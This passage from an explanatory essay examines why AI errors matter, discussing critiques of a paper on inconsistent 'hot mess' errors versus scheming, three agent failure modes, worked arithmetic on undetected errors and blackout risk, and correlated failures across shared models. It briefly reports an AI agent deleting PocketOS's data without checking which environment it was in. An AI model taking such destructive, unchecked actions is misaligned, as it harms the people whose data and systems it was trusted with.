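The researchers accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post overstated the implications for alignment. They revised the post. The study is still reasonable evidence that the 2025 models' errors on long tasks were often inconsistent, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a future system could have a dangerous goal.

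Inconsistent errors may also have several causes. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes three. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction during a long task, never look for the information that would reveal a danger, or choose badly despite having all the relevant information. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix only the first problem, and prompting the agent to ask for more information should fix only the second.

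The post predicts that these two changes would prevent most failures, but nobody appears to have tested this. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data without checking which environment it was in seems to have had the second problem. If the prediction is right, much of the danger from unreliable AI is an engineering problem. The post still treats this danger as more urgent than scheming because companies are already giving unreliable agents real work.

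### Why harm can grow as error rates fall

In the arguments about capability, errors are evidence about how soon dangerous AI could arrive. Here they are evidence about what kind of harm to expect. The number of errors that do damage depends on how much people use AI as well as on how often it fails:

undetected errors = number of uses × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches

The numbers in this table are invented.

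| | Uses per year | Error rate | Errors | Share nobody catches | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early system | 1 million | 5% | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Later system | 20 million | 1% | 200,000 | 60% | 120,000 |

The later system makes errors at a fifth of the earlier rate, but it produces twelve times as many undetected errors because people use it more and check it less. Its error rate would have to fall to about one in 1,200 to bring undetected errors back down to 10,000.

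Something like this may be happening in the courts. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving AI-invented material grew almost twentyfold between May 2025 and October 2026, while leading models became much better at recalling facts. Growing use of AI is an obvious explanation, though courts may also have become better at noticing invented material.

More errors in total do not necessarily mean that AI has made things worse. If people would otherwise have done the same 20 million tasks with a 3% error rate, they would have made 600,000 errors instead of 200,000. A fair comparison is with what would have happened without AI, including how many errors people would have caught and which tasks nobody would have done.

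Most errors are also minor, and even a very large number of errors about football fixtures would not be a catastrophe. For large-scale harm, the severity of the worst errors matters more than the total number of errors. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day about a power grid, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a major blackout. The chance of at least one major blackout in a year is about 31%. If a later system is ten times as safe per decision but makes 100 times as many decisions, the chance rises to about 97%.

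Random errors are most dangerous when a single system controls something vital, while consistent errors can be dangerous wherever many people depend on the same model. If a million companies use the same model and each has an independent 1% chance of a failure on a given day, about 10,000 will have one, and the other 990,000 can carry on and help. If the model instead makes the same mistake whenever a particular date or software update arrives, all million could fail at once. A second copy of the model might catch a random error, but it would probably repeat a consistent one.

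Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slow to hand decisions to AI where mistakes would be serious, which would limit exposure to its errors. The West Midlands Police case is a reason to doubt that official caution is enough. A false claim from Copilot went into an official report in October 2025, and the following January the chief constable still told a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI to prepare it.
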